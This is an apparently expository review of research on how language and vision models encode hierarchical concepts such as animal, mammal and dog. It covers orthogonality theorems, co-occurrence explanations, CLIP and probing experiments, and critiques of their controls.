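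This condition has a strong consequence. Adding the animal vector ℓ shifts the log-odds of "cat" against "dog" by ℓ·(g(cat) − g(dog)). The shift has to be zero, so "dog" and "cat" must have equal dot products with ℓ. The same argument applies to any two animal words, and to any two words that are not animals. The dot product with ℓ therefore takes only two values across the vocabulary, and with a suitable choice of origin the lower one is zero. The higher value gives the vector a natural length, and with this length

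ℓ·g(y) / |ℓ|² = 1 if y is an animal word, and 0 otherwise.

We call this ratio the projection of y on the concept. The definition allows no degrees of membership, so "penguin" has to be exactly as much a bird as "sparrow". Park and colleagues expect training to produce vectors whose projections scatter narrowly around 1 and 0 rather than equal them exactly.

### Refinements at right angles

The main theorem concerns a parent and a child, such as animal and mammal:

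ℓ_animal·(ℓ_mammal − ℓ_animal) = 0

Adding the difference ℓ_mammal − ℓ_animal moves probability from other animals to mammals. The distinction between mammals and other animals is subordinate to "animal", so adding the animal vector must not change how probability is split between them. In causal coordinates, the animal vector is therefore perpendicular to the difference.

Take animal = (1, 0, 0), mammal = (1, 1, 0) and dog = (1, 1, 1). The step from animal to mammal is (0, 1, 0), which is perpendicular to animal. The step from mammal to dog is (0, 0, 1), which is perpendicular to mammal and also to the previous step. The concept vectors themselves are far from perpendicular. The cosine is 0.71 between animal and mammal and 0.82 between mammal and dog, and the vectors get longer down the hierarchy. Word vectors that fit these three concepts are easy to find:

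| Word | Word vector | Projection on animal | Projection on mammal | Projection on dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | (1, 1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| whale | (1, 1, −2) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| sparrow | (1, −1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| chair | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All four words obey the hierarchy rule, but the right angles don't guarantee that other activations will. For example, the vector (0, 2, 0), which matches no word in the table, has a projection of 0 on animal and 1 on mammal. A network with perfect hierarchical geometry can therefore still produce activations that the probes classify as "mammal" but not "animal".

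Park and colleagues describe a practical consequence for sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations into many separate features. Features for animal, mammal and bird overlap strongly and may be hard to tell apart, whereas features for animal, mammal − animal and bird − animal should separate more cleanly.

### Categories as polytopes

A set of alternatives, such as {mammal, bird, reptile, fish}, corresponds to the convex hull of its members' vectors, which is a polytope with one corner per alternative. If the model can give the alternatives any combination of probabilities, this polytope is a simplex, which is a triangle for three alternatives and a tetrahedron for four. If the vectors for mammal, bird and fish lay on one line, the model could not produce every combination, because moving along the line could not make fish more likely without changing the odds of mammal against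 bird.

The edges of the polytope are differences such as ℓ_bird − ℓ_mammal, and the theorem implies that all of them are perpendicular to the animal vector. Moving along the animal vector changes whether the next word names an animal, while the position inside the polytope determines which kind of animal it names. A deeper hierarchy adds more polytopes, each perpendicular to those above it.

### The test on WordNet

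To test the theory, Park and colleagues collected the words under each WordNet concept, added plurals, verb tenses and capitalised forms, and kept the concepts with at least 50 words in Gemma's vocabulary. This left 593 noun concepts and 364 verb concepts. They estimated each vector with a variant of linear discriminant analysis, a method that looks for a direction along which a concept's words lie close together and far from the rest. Its formula is

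ℓ = (u·m) u, where u is Cov(g_w)⁻¹ m scaled to length 1

Here m is the average of the concept's word vectors, and Cov(g_w) describes how they scatter around m. Most concepts have far fewer words than the space has dimensions, so the researchers used a stabilised estimate of Cov(g_w).

They first fitted each vector to 70% of a concept's words and projected the other 30% onto it. For most concepts, these projections averaged close to 1, while those of random words were close to 0. When they shuffled the vectors among the words, the held-out projections fell to about 0. This is good evidence that the words of a concept share a component. But the test is easier to pass than one that holds out a whole child concept, because "dog" can be in the training part while "dogs" is in the test part.

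They then checked the effect of adding a parent-level vector on log-odds:

| Vector added | Shift between the parents | Shift between two children |
|---|---|---|
| plant to animal | 5.13 ± 1.17 | mammal to reptile: −0.06 ± 1.22 |
| fluid to solid | 9.83 ± 1.11 | crystal to food: 0.38 ± 1.54 |
| scientist to contestant | 14.42 ± 0.95 | athlete to player: −0.15 ± 1.14 |

The averages fit the theory well, but the standard deviations fit it less well, because under the theory the shift should be zero for every pair of words, not just on average. A shift of 1.22 changes the odds of a particular mammal against a particular reptile by a factor of 3.4. The shifts don't depend on the text, so this experiment is a calculation on the unembedding vectors and doesn't test how the model generates text.

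The cosine between ℓ_parent and ℓ_child − ℓ_parent, which tests the theorem itself, was close to zero throughout the noun hierarchy. Results were similar for verbs, and for nouns in LLaMA-3-8B. The cosines were not close to zero when the vectors were centred but not whitened.

These results all concern the output end of the network. The word lists contain only single-token words, and each word has one unembedding vector even if it has several meanings. The concept "animal" means that the next word names an animal, not that the input shows one. The whitening step works only for the final layer, and Park and colleagues leave open the geometry of the internal layers, which most probes read from.

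### What comes for free

In a space of 2,048 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions typically has a magnitude of about 1/√2048, or 0.02. Almost all pairs of directions are therefore nearly perpendicular, so a cosine close to zero may be due to chance.

In one of two controls for this, Park and colleagues replaced the parent with a randomly chosen concept, and the cosine moved far from zero. But if the child vector c and the random concept's vector r are unrelated and equal in length, they are nearly perpendicular, and the cosine between r and c − r is about −0.71 because c − r contains −r. The control therefore shows only that a child overlaps with its parent more than with a random concept, which is expected.

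In the more informative control, which used the shuffled word vectors, the cosines stayed close to zero because a child's words are a subset of its parent's. If each concept vector is the average of its word vectors, which according to Park and colleagues resembles their estimate, the theorem holds exactly when the average projection of the child's words on the parent vector equals that vector's length. For example, the parent could be the nonsense category {dog, sandwich, running, France, scientist, diamond}, with six perpendicular word vectors of equal length. Each word's projection on the average of all six equals the length of that average, so any subset, such as {dog, sandwich, running}, satisfies the theorem perfectly.

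To remove this effect, Park and colleagues estimated every concept from its own random 70% of the words, so that a child's words were no longer all among its parent's. The cosines for the real vectors stayed near zero, while those for shuffled vectors fell to about −0.2, roughly as the averages would predict. With shuffled vectors, the 30% or so of the child's words missing from the parent's list have a projection of 0, which lowers the average to 0.7. If the parent has twice as many words as the child, the cosine is then −0.24. With the real vectors, the missing words still have projections near 1, as the held-out words did before. The control is sound, but it confirms that the words of a concept share a component, which the projections had already shown. It adds little evidence for a special geometry of parents and children.

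Other researchers took the objection much further by running the published code, with the same settings, on word lists that should not show the pattern. One list contained words for emotions, in categories such as joy and sadness. The joy words were perpendicular to the sadness vector, as in the animal hierarchy, although one might expect opposites to point in opposite directions. Another list contained five nonsense categories, each with about a hundred unrelated objects. These categories also showed the right angles, and they formed simplices as neat as those of the animal categories. Even a random, untrained unembedding matrix produced both the right angles and the simplices for the animal words.

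The critics explain that whitening pushes the word vectors as far apart as it can. If a model had at least as many dimensions as tokens, whitening would make nearly all of its word vectors perpendicular, and every invented hierarchy would satisfy the theorem, as the nonsense category above does. Gemma has 125 tokens for every dimension, so its vectors cannot all be perpendicular, but with so many dimensions most are nearly perpendicular, and the theorem should hold approximately by default. The simplices are even less surprising, because four points form a tetrahedron unless they all lie in one plane, which is very unlikely in 2,048 dimensions. The critics conclude that the right angles and polytopes provide no specific information about trained language models, and that a coordinate system in which joy and sadness look unrelated is a poor tool for studying them.

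The argument about simplices seems decisive, and so does the one about right angles when the parent's words include all of the child's. The example of joy and sadness is less convincing, because in Park and colleagues' theory every word outside a concept should have a projection of 0 on it, and "joy" is as much outside "sadness" as "chair" is. The difference between the two concepts' vectors represents their opposition, and it can move an activation either way. Park and colleagues do not respond to these experiments, but their results on held-out words are a partial answer, because random vectors fail that test. The similarity between siblings is also a partial answer. In the real model, concepts that are close together in WordNet have similar vectors, whereas after shuffling, siblings are nearly perpendicular and only concepts that share words stay similar.

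The theorem does not require siblings to be similar. If animal = (1, 0, 0), mammal = (1, 1, 0) and bird = (1, −1, 0), both refinements are perpendicular to animal, but the cosine between mammal and bird is zero because the refinements point in opposite directions. The similarity of siblings is therefore an additional fact about the model, and it is harder to dismiss than the right angles.

### An explanation from word co-occurrence

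Why would siblings have similar vectors? Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, trace the pattern to how often words appear near each other in text. They start with word2vec, an older method that gives each word a single vector based on such counts. Let P_i be the frequency of word i, and P_ij the probability that i and j occur within the same short stretch of text. The method approximately chooses the vectors so that their dot products match

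M_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / ½(P_ij + P_i P_j)

This is positive for words that occur together more often than chance would predict.

The theory assumes that M_ij depends only on the distance between the two words in the WordNet hierarchy, apart from noise that the analysis neglects. It also assumes that M_ij is always positive and falls as the distance grows. On average, real text fits both assumptions fairly well. Nava and Wyart found that M_ij declines roughly exponentially with distance, and for a small hierarchy of organisms they used M = 1.967 × e^(−1.235 × distance).

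The consequences are easy to see with the four leaves dog, whale, sparrow and penguin. Siblings are two links apart and cousins four. Write a for the value of M between a word and itself, b for siblings and c for cousins:

| | dog | whale | sparrow | penguin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | a | b | c | c |
| whale | b | a | c | c |
| sparrow | c | c | a | b |
| penguin | c | c | b | a |

The eigenvectors of this matrix are the main directions in which the word vectors vary, and the eigenvalues measure how much they vary along each. The pattern (1, 1, 1, 1), which treats all leaves alike, has eigenvalue a + b + 2c. The pattern (1, 1, −1, −1), which separates mammals from birds, has eigenvalue a + b − 2c. The patterns that separate dog from whale and sparrow from penguin each have eigenvalue a − b. With the fitted formula, these values are 2.16, 2.11 and 1.80. The split between mammals and birds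 is stronger than the splits within them whenever b is larger than c, which holds if siblings occur together more often than cousins do.

Nava and Wyart prove the general version for complete binary trees of any depth that include the words for the broader concepts. The strongest pattern varies only with depth in the tree. The leading patterns that divide branches are ordered from coarse to fine, starting with the split at the root.

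The test of this prediction used binary trees of 15 words each, sampled from WordNet with ambiguous words excluded. It compared the predicted leading eigenvectors with those computed from word2vec vectors and from Gemma-2B's unembedding vectors. Eigenvectors for splits at the same level have equal eigenvalues and can mix freely, so the test compared the spaces spanned by the top eigenvectors rather than the individual eigenvectors. In both cases, the agreement was well above that for shuffled words. For Gemma, it held with and without whitening. The pattern therefore cannot be a product of whitening, which matters for the dispute about right angles.

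They also repeated Park and colleagues' test on vectors built from the fitted exponential formula alone. The refinements were again nearly perpendicular to the parents, even with a separate 70% of the words for each concept. Symmetry explains much of this result. In a balanced tree, the words under "mammal" and those under "bird" have the same average projection on the animal vector. If concept vectors are averages, this projection has to be close to 1, and only the word "animal" itself slightly upsets the balance. Their only baseline was the random parent, which would give a value far from zero in any case. The experiment therefore shows that co-occurrence is sufficient to produce the right angles, but not that it is necessary.

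Nava and Wyart conclude that the geometry may be useful to a language model, but that usefulness is not why it arises. The evidence for this is strong for word2vec, which learns only from which words appear together. For Gemma, the evidence is that its vectors resemble word2vec's, since the theory does not cover how transformers train. Nava and Wyart also assume that related words appear together, without explaining why people write that way.

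### Hierarchy in CLIP

The hierarchy in image models cannot come from word counts alone. In *Provable Cross-Modal Transfer of Hierarchical Concept Structure in CLIP Embeddings*, Nguyen, Ding and colleagues (2026) examine CLIP, which trains an image encoder and a text encoder together so that a picture and its caption receive similar vectors. They argue that a concept should be more similar to its descendants than to concepts on other branches, a more basic property of a hierarchy that right angles do not capture. For example, "mammal" should have a higher cosine similarity with "whale" than with "sparrow" or "penguin".

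They measure how far a model falls short of this with what may be called the misordered share, which would be zero for a perfect hierarchy. For each concept between the root and the leaves, they use its cosine with its least similar descendant as a threshold, then calculate the percentage of concepts on other branches whose cosine with it is at least that high. They adjust the threshold so that a few outlying descendants do not dominate the result. Each concept's image vector is the average over its ImageNet images, and the hierarchy comes from WordNet.

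| Image vectors | Real hierarchy | Shuffled hierarchy |
|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 26.5% | 51.0% |
| Untrained CLIP encoder | 27.9% | 56.8% |
| Trained CLIP encoder | 3.0% | 32.9% |
| Random vectors | 76.0% | 76.3% |

The first two rows are surprising. An untrained image encoder with random weights reflects the hierarchy far better than chance, but no better than the raw pixels. Some of the hierarchy must therefore be in the photographs, perhaps because photographs of related animals show similar shapes and backgrounds. Training then reduces the misordered share to about a tenth. The untrained text encoder, by contrast, had a high misordered share at all levels of the hierarchy, and only training reduced it.

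Averaging may account for part of the effect in the images. The vector for "mammal" is an average that includes all the dog pictures, so it is bound to resemble the vector for "dog", just as the average for a nonsense category would resemble the averages of its subsets. Shuffling the hierarchy controls for this only if the shuffling is done before the averaging. A researcher who finds a hierarchy in an image model should also run the same analysis on an untrained copy and on the raw pixels before attributing the hierarchy to training.

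Nguyen and colleagues then explain how the text encoder could acquire the hierarchy from the images. People caption a photograph of a Labrador "Labrador", "dog" or "animal", so the caption "dog" occurs with pictures of many breeds. Training pulls the text vector for "dog" towards the pictures that carry this caption and pushes it away from pictures in general. For a simplified, linear version of the training objective, the best text vector for a concept k is proportional to

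(average of the images captioned k) − ξ_k × (average of all images)

where ξ_k is a number that depends on how common the caption is. For instance, if dogs lie at (2, −2, 0.3) and whales at (2, 2, −0.3), the images captioned "mammal" have an average of (2, 0, 0), provided that half show dogs and half show whales. The differences between the two animals cancel, and the text vector points along what they have in common. The vector for "bird" would point the opposite way if the birds mirrored the mammals.

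The proof treats the image vectors as fixed and lets each text vector take any value, so it leaves out the text encoder. It assumes that each leaf's image vectors scatter randomly around a centre, that each parent's centre is the average of the leaf centres below it, and that a parent's captions cover those leaves evenly. If the scatter and the average of all image vectors are small enough compared with the concept vectors, then with high probability the misordered share for text is no higher than the share for images, counting near misses among the images as misordered. The same holds for CLIP's actual objective, as long as a strong penalty keeps the text vectors short.

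In simulations, the hierarchy also transferred with a much weaker penalty than the proof requires. Reassigning the broader captions to random images while keeping each caption's frequency the same substantially raised the misordered share for text. The transfer therefore depends on which images have the caption "animal", not just on how many do. The theory also predicts that concepts that never appear in a caption all receive the same text vector, so the model cannot place them in the hierarchy. The theory does not cover the joint training of both encoders or explain why photographs have a hierarchical structure.

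## How well hierarchies are decoded in practice

Researchers have used probes to recover different amounts of detail about a hierarchy. Some probes identify a concept's parent. Others estimate its depth, the number of links between it and the root, which can be the same for concepts with different parents, such as "dog" and "sparrow". Others only predict which of two concepts is broader, and a probe can correctly predict that "furniture" is broader than "spaniel" without identifying the parent of either. Success at one of these tasks therefore doesn't imply success at the others.

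### Which parent a thing has

The main evidence on parents comes from *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, by Sakata and colleagues. Their method, Linear Hierarchical Encoding, exploits the way a language model answers a question. A prompt names an item such as Cairo, lists several possible parents and asks for the right one. The model computes its activations for the answer partly from its activation at "Cairo", and the method approximates this computation with a linear map:

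R(s) = W s + b

The vector s is the activation at the child's last token, and R(s) approximates the average activation over the parent's tokens at a later layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, s comes from layer 12 and the parent's activation from layer 21. The matrix W is an average Jacobian, whose entries measure how much each number in the parent's activation changes when one number in the child's activation changes slightly. Sakata and colleagues estimated each map from only eight examples. They computed a separate map for each depth in each subject area, because the step from city to country may not work like the step from country to region.

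To classify a new child, the decoder needs a vector for each parent that it can compare with the activations of children. The method obtains one by sending the parent's activation o back through the map:

v = W†(o − b)

It averages the result over the examples with this parent and scales the average to length 1. W† is a low-rank pseudo-inverse, which reverses W only along the directions where W has its strongest effects. This helps because the exact inverse can amplify noise. For example, if b is zero and W doubles the first coordinate but multiplies the second by 0.01, the exact inverse turns the parent activation (4, 0.05) into (2, 5). The second coordinate now dominates, though it may be only noise. The rank-one pseudo-inverse gives (2, 0).

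For a new child with activation a, the decoder computes v·a for every candidate parent and picks the parent with the largest value. The vector v acts like the weights w in a linear probe, but there is no threshold. The decoder always picks exactly one parent at each depth, so it cannot reject an item that belongs under none of them. Its choices at different depths are not constrained to agree, and they sometimes contradict each other.

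Sakata and colleagues tested four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on hierarchies of locations, persons, organisations, organisms and research topics. Many of the names take several tokens, such as "Babe Ruth" (a baseball player and therefore an athlete), so the single-token method of Park and colleagues can't be used. Sakata and colleagues kept only facts that the model got right in a multiple-choice test with five options. For Llama 3.1 8B, this left 25,037 of the 27,971 items at the bottom of the location hierarchy, but only 1,959 of the 4,464 research topics. The results therefore cover only facts that the model can already report, plus some that it guessed correctly.

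The researchers then held out whole branches of each hierarchy. For locations, the maps came from Europe, the Americas and Oceania, and the test used Asia and Africa. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over depths:

| Domain | Parents just above the leaves | Accuracy, Linear Hierarchical Encoding | Accuracy, linear SVM | Accuracy, averaging | Intervention success, Linear Hierarchical Encoding |
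|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organisations | 18 | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| Persons | 33 | 0.89 | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Organisms | 48 | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.57 |
| Research topics | 140 | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| Locations | 168 | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.67 |

The averaging method uses the mean activation of a parent's children as the parent's vector. The linear support vector machine (SVM) is an ordinary linear probe. It cannot predict a parent that is missing from its training data, so Sakata and colleagues trained it on part of the test data. It still did worse than Linear Hierarchical Encoding in every domain. Because there were so few examples per map, this mainly shows that Linear Hierarchical Encoding learns a lot from very little data. An SVM with hundreds of examples per parent might well perform as well.

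The differences between domains are hard to interpret. Accuracy mostly falls as the number of parents just above the leaves rises, which suggests that organisations may be easier than research topics because there are fewer parents to choose from. Comparisons between depths have the same problem. Picking the right country out of 168 is much harder than picking the right continent out of five, but the table's averages weight both steps equally. Sakata and colleagues plot accuracy at each depth separately and correct it for chance, which is the fairer way to compare levels.

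Larger models were no easier to decode. On facts that all four models knew, accuracy averaged over the five domains was 0.85 for the smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, and 0.78 for the largest, Qwen3 14B. The researchers chose the layers and rank for each model to maximize the average of accuracy and intervention success, the same two scores they report, so all these figures may be a little too high.

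This study ran neither of the two tests described earlier, the random-grouping control and the strict held-out-child test. The control is less important here because of the study's design. A probe trained on Asian cities could separate almost any grouping of them in 4,096 dimensions, but the maps used here come from other continents, so they can't have been fitted to arbitrary groups of Asian cities. Because the test branches contain new parents as well as new children, the experiment instead tests whether the step from child to parent works the same way in an unfamiliar part of the hierarchy, and to a considerable extent it does.

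A more serious worry is that "Cairo" and "Egypt" are associated in many ways besides Cairo being part of Egypt. A decoder that picked the candidate most closely associated with "Cairo" would also choose Egypt over Morocco. Adding the Nile as a candidate would make the test harder, because the Nile is closely associated with Cairo but is not its parent.

### Changing the parent by intervention

To find out whether the model uses these vectors, Sakata and colleagues edited the child's activation h at every layer:

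h ← h + β |h| (v_target − v_original)

The number β sets the strength of the edit. With "part of France" as the original parent and "part of Germany" as the target, the edit should make the model place Paris in Germany. An edit succeeds if the model then assigns a higher probability to the target than to the original parent. One successful edit made the model classify the baseball player Hank Aaron as a soccer player. Another was meant to make it classify LeBron James as a tennis player, but the model still classified him as a basketball player.

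In Llama 3.1 8B, 35% to 67% of interventions succeeded, depending on the domain, compared with 20% to 58% for SVM directions and 5% to 42% for averaged activations. This is good evidence that the vectors have some influence on the output. However, the comparison leaves out random directions, which would be useful because the criterion involves only two answers. An edit that destroyed the original answer without favouring any other could pass about half the time by chance.

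Interventions can fail even when decoding is accurate. In Qwen3 14B, decoding accuracy for organisms was 0.80 on the shared facts, but only 12% of interventions succeeded. Sakata and colleagues suggest that the representations that matter for this model's predictions may not be linear. Results in their appendix suggest a simpler explanation, that a low success rate may reflect the prompt more than the geometry of the model. When they replaced the multiple-choice prompt with plain sentences of the form "X is a Y", the success rate in this model rose from 12% to 47% for organisms and from 28% to 78% for persons. With such prompts, success rates for Llama 3.1 8B ranged from 57% to 92%.

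When a map from one domain was applied to another in Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy stayed fairly high for many pairs of domains, but intervention success dropped sharply, in some cases almost to zero. According to Sakata and colleagues, the cues for decoding parents are partly shared between domains, but the features that drive predictions are specific to each domain. The result also fits the worry about association, because if the activations for "Cairo" and "Egypt" are already similar, a map trained on athletes may preserve enough of that similarity to match them.

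Scores were highest when the pseudo-inverse had a rank of about 150 to 250, in models whose activations have 3,072 to 5,120 dimensions. Sakata and colleagues conclude that hierarchical information occupies a fairly small subspace. This is the rank of a map that has to distinguish all the parents at one depth, and each parent still has a single direction.

They also claim that hierarchies have a similar shape in all five domains. They measured this with persistent homology, which grows a ball around each point and records the sizes at which clusters merge and loops appear or disappear. The distance between the resulting summaries averaged 1.88 between hierarchical domains and 4.87 between these domains and nouns from ordinary texts such as film reviews. But the hierarchical vectors had been passed through the inverse map and scaled to length 1, while the nouns' activations came directly from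 the model, which may account for some of the difference. A better baseline would process the nouns the same way.

### How deep a thing lies

Within a branch such as Asia, the parent vectors in Llama 3.1 8B tend to separate by depth along their main directions of variation. In *H-Probes*, Dawes, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tried to decode depth directly. They randomly numbered the nodes of small binary trees, each with three or seven nodes, and prompted a language model to give the shortest path from one node to another, sometimes through a third. They recorded the activations at the node numbers in the model's answer. Because the numbers are random, nothing the model learned in training about "7" indicates its place in the tree. The experiment therefore tests whether a model can build a hierarchy from its prompt, rather than whether it learned in training that whales are mammals.

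The researchers first reduced the activations to their ten strongest directions of variation and then trained two probes:

depth of i ≈ w·x_i + b

distance between i and j ≈ |B x_i − B x_j|

The depth probe is an ordinary linear regression. The distance probe uses a matrix B, fitted so that the straight-line distance between two activations multiplied by B matches the number of links between their nodes.

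A probe that fits straight-line distances to the number of links between concepts would have some error even on a perfect network. Mammal is one link away from animal, dog and whale, which are all two links away from each other. To match these numbers exactly, mammal would have to be halfway between dog and whale and also halfway between dog and animal, which would put whale and animal at the same point. Squared distances can match exactly, for example with animal at (0, 0, 0), mammal at (1, 0, 0), dog at (1, 1, 0) and whale at (1, 0, 1). Dawes and colleagues used straight-line distances, so their probe's correlation with the true distances is more informative than the size of its error.

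In the largest model that writes out its reasoning before answering (14 billion parameters), both probes worked best between about layers 25 and 35. They were more accurate when the model had solved the task correctly. They also clearly outperformed baselines with shuffled nodes, which are this task's counterpart to the random-grouping control.

Probes trained on trees with one or two levels below the root transferred less uniformly to trees with three or four. The distance probe's predictions still correlated well with the true distances, but the correlation for depth fell to about 0.2 to 0.3. Dawes and colleagues suggest this is because distance depends only on how two nodes relate to each other, whereas depth requires a stable reference to the root.

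The probe may do well only because it detects each node's position in the answer, not the structure of the tree. On a shortest path, the number of links between two nodes equals the number of steps between them in the answer. If the model writes dog, mammal, animal, bird, then dog and bird are three links apart in the tree and three places apart in the list. The two measures can differ only for paths through a third node, because those paths may double back. A probe that detected only position would therefore do well on this task, transfer easily to deeper trees and beat the shuffled baseline. Comparing pairs of nodes that are equally far apart in the answer but not in the tree would show whether this is the case.

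Dawes and colleagues also tried more natural material. For school mathematics problems, they asked a language model to judge which solution steps depended on which others, and treated the result as a hierarchy. In the 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, the best correlations were 0.49 for depth and 0.29 for distance. On questions about leaves and common ancestors from HiBench, a collection of hierarchical tasks, they were 0.91 for depth and 0.37 for distance. In both cases depth was easier to decode than distance, but the reverse was true for larger trees, so neither quantity seems to be generally easier.

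Removing the subspace that the probes found reduced the accuracy of the path answers about as much as removing the six strongest directions of variation in the model's reasoning. On the mathematics problems, removing the probes' subspace lowered a chat model's accuracy by 34 percentage points, compared with 6 for a random subspace of the same size. The reasoning model's accuracy fell by only 5.5 and 2.7 points, respectively. The models seem to depend on these directions in at least some settings, but not necessarily for information about hierarchy, since directions that encode position would also matter for writing out a path.

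### Which of two concepts is broader

A probe that correctly classifies "animal" as broader than "dog" has decoded the direction of the link between them. In *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, Diera and Scherp (2026) put pairs of words from WordNet into neutral sentences such as "A and B are connected". They trained a single linear probe to classify B as broader than A, narrower, a synonym, an antonym or unrelated. Each of the five classes had 1,000 pairs, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. No word appeared in both the training and the test set, which matters because a probe could otherwise learn that "animal" tends to be the broader word in any pair.

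| Relation of B to A | Pythia-70M | GPT-2 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broader | 54% | 56% | 75% |
| Narrower | 58% | 64% | 84% |
| Synonym | 49% | 54% | 74% |
| Antonym | 68% | 73% | 98% |
| Unrelated | 55% | 68% | 93% |

These are accuracies at the best layer for each relation. Averages over all layers were at most nine points lower, so the information is spread across the network. Larger models did better on every relation, but even in Llama 3.1 8B, the probe missed a quarter of the pairs in which B was broader.

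The study did not test random groupings of concepts (its "unrelated" class serves another purpose) and did not hold out a child of a known parent. The pairs with a broader B and those with a narrower B also did not overlap, so the two sets may contain somewhat different kinds of words, and the probe could use that difference instead of the direction of the relation. Presenting every pair in both orders would remove this shortcut.

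Diera and Scherp also found an asymmetry between the "broader" and "narrower" relations. They selected the sparse autoencoder features with the largest weights in a probe. Adding the features for "B is broader" to unrelated pairs easily shifted the probe towards that answer, but deleting them from pairs where B was broader had little effect. For "B is narrower", both adding and deleting features changed the probe's answer. They conclude that the model encodes the "broader" relation redundantly and the "narrower" relation more compactly. They measured the effect on the probe's answer, not on the model's next word, so the result shows what the probe can decode but not what the model uses.

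Other evidence about breadth comes from embedding models for search engines, which turn each text into one vector so that similar texts receive similar vectors. Matryoshka training makes the beginning of this vector usable on its own, so a program can search with only the first 64 of 768 numbers, for example, though less precisely. Kim and Joe (2026), in *Peeling the Matryoshka*, tested whether the early numbers also capture the broad categories of a taxonomy. For each concept, they found the ten nearest neighbours and counted how many belonged to the same category. In three models, this count was higher with the first numbers of the vector than with the last numbers or a random selection of equal length, and the difference was greatest for short selections.

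This comparison requires no probe, so there is nothing to overfit. But it doesn't quite show that early numbers encode broad categories and later ones fine categories. Matryoshka training puts the most useful information first, and vectors with more information should group concepts of any kind better. It would be more informative to check whether lengthening the vector helps fine categories more than broad ones. A random grouping of concepts would not be a useful control, because there is no reason to expect unrelated concepts to be neighbours.

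Kim and Joe then trained a probe called PEEL to decode the direction of each link. It multiplies an embedding by a matrix, adds a bias and replaces negative results with zero, which gives 128 numbers per concept. Training pushes the parent's numbers to be no larger than the child's in every position. The violation score measures how far concept i is from being broader than concept j:

v(i, j) = Σ max(0, f_k(i) − f_k(j))²

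Here f_k(i) is the k-th number for concept i. If mammal is at (1, 1, 0) and dog is at (1, 1, 1), then v(mammal, dog) is 0 and v(dog, mammal) is 1, so mammal is the broader concept. If animal is at (1, 0, 0), v(animal, dog) is also 0, so the score identifies ancestors but doesn't always distinguish the direct parent from the others. An algorithm builds a hierarchy by searching for the tree with the lowest total violation, and can then add links for concepts with several parents.

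Kim and Joe trained their probe on 80% of the links in a taxonomy of 8,033 Wikipedia categories. The decoded hierarchy scored 0.885 on Graph F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that compares the neighbourhoods of concepts in the decoded and original hierarchies. The taxonomy has 14,673 links, or about 1.8 per concept, so a concept in the test set will often have another of its links in the training set. This makes the test easier than one that uses only child concepts held out of training.

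The same probe scored 0.931 on 61 subject categories from a repository of scientific papers, without any training on them. This transfer is more impressive because the whole taxonomy was new, but the taxonomy is small and has only two levels. OLLM, a system that uses a fine-tuned language model, scored 0.644 and 0.633 on the two datasets. Kim and Joe acknowledge that this comparison is uneven, since PEEL receives the correct list of concepts and OLLM has to find them in documents.

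### Coarse and fine labels in image classifiers

In image classifiers, researchers can track a hierarchy across both layers and training. In *Hypernym Bias*, Malashin, Yachnaya and Mullin (2025) trained several networks on the thousand classes of ImageNet and sorted the classes into three groups: animals (398), artifacts (522) and others (80). They also made random groups of the same sizes. They got a coarse prediction by looking up the group of the class the network predicted. If the network predicts "tabby cat" when the true class is "lynx", the fine prediction is wrong but the coarse one is right, because both are animals.

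Random groups also forgive some errors. If the network predicts the right class with probability P, and group r contains a share p_r of the images, its expected accuracy on random groups is

P + (1 − P) × Σ p_r²

For these three groups, the sum is 0.522² + 0.398² + 0.080² = 0.44. A ResNet-50 with 79% accuracy on the fine classes should therefore reach about 88% on random groups, and it reached 87.6%. On the real groups, it reached 97.7%, so its predictions clearly pass the random-grouping control. 89% of its fine errors stayed within the right real group, compared with 41% for random groups.

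The difference appeared early in training. ResNet-50 needed 6 epochs (passes through the training images) to reach 95% of its best accuracy on the real groups and 64 epochs on the random ones. When the researchers divided only the animals into smaller groups, the advantage shrank but did not disappear:

| Number of animal groups | Epochs for real groups | Epochs for random groups |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 46 |
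| 4 | 13 | 105 |
| 8 | 25 | 114 |
| 18 | 48 | 114 |

Malashin and colleagues suggest that features shared by many classes, such as those common to most animals, occur more often in the training images, so the network learns them sooner. They found the same pattern when they fine-tuned BERT, a language model, to sort encyclopedia entries into 14 classes, which they grouped into five broader ones.

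One might expect the coarse categories to appear in the early layers as well. To check this, they trained linear probes on each stage of a ResNet-18, either directly on the three groups or on all thousand classes, in which case they looked up the group of the predicted class:

| Stage | Coarse accuracy, trained on 3 groups | Coarse accuracy, trained on 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.4% | 73.2% |
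| 2 | 77.9% | 79.6% |
| 3 | 87.3% | 87.7% |
| 4 | 93.4% | 95.5% |
| Output | 92.6% | 95.8% |

Always answering "artifact" would give 52%. The direct probe is already 18 points above this baseline at the first stage, almost half of the 41-point margin it reaches by the fourth. Fine classes become decodable later in the network, as Alain and Bengio's error rates for ResNet-50 showed. But accuracy on the coarse categories keeps rising almost to the end of the network, so the early layers do not contain everything a linear probe needs to decode them. Malashin and colleagues found the same in the other networks they probed, and rejected the idea that the network recognises coarse categories in its early layers and fine ones later.

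The probes trained on a thousand classes did better even on the coarse task. The researchers attribute this to regularisation, meaning that the more detailed labels keep the probe from overfitting. These probes may also do better because choosing the highest of a thousand scores and then looking up its group is not a linear operation. It allows a boundary with many flat pieces, as in the earlier example where whales and dogs lie on either side of sparrows. Only the probes trained directly on the three groups measure whether "animal" is linearly decodable. The researchers did not repeat the layer experiment with random groups or run a held-out-child test.

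Doimo (2025), in *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks*, a thesis dated 2022, used no probes or labels and instead looked for density peaks, regions of activation space where many images cluster. A ResNet-152 trained on ImageNet had one peak at layer 34 and two at layer 97, one for animals and one for objects. Peaks for individual classes emerged around layer 140. The peaks appeared in the same order during training. In a vision transformer, they developed similarly but more gradually.

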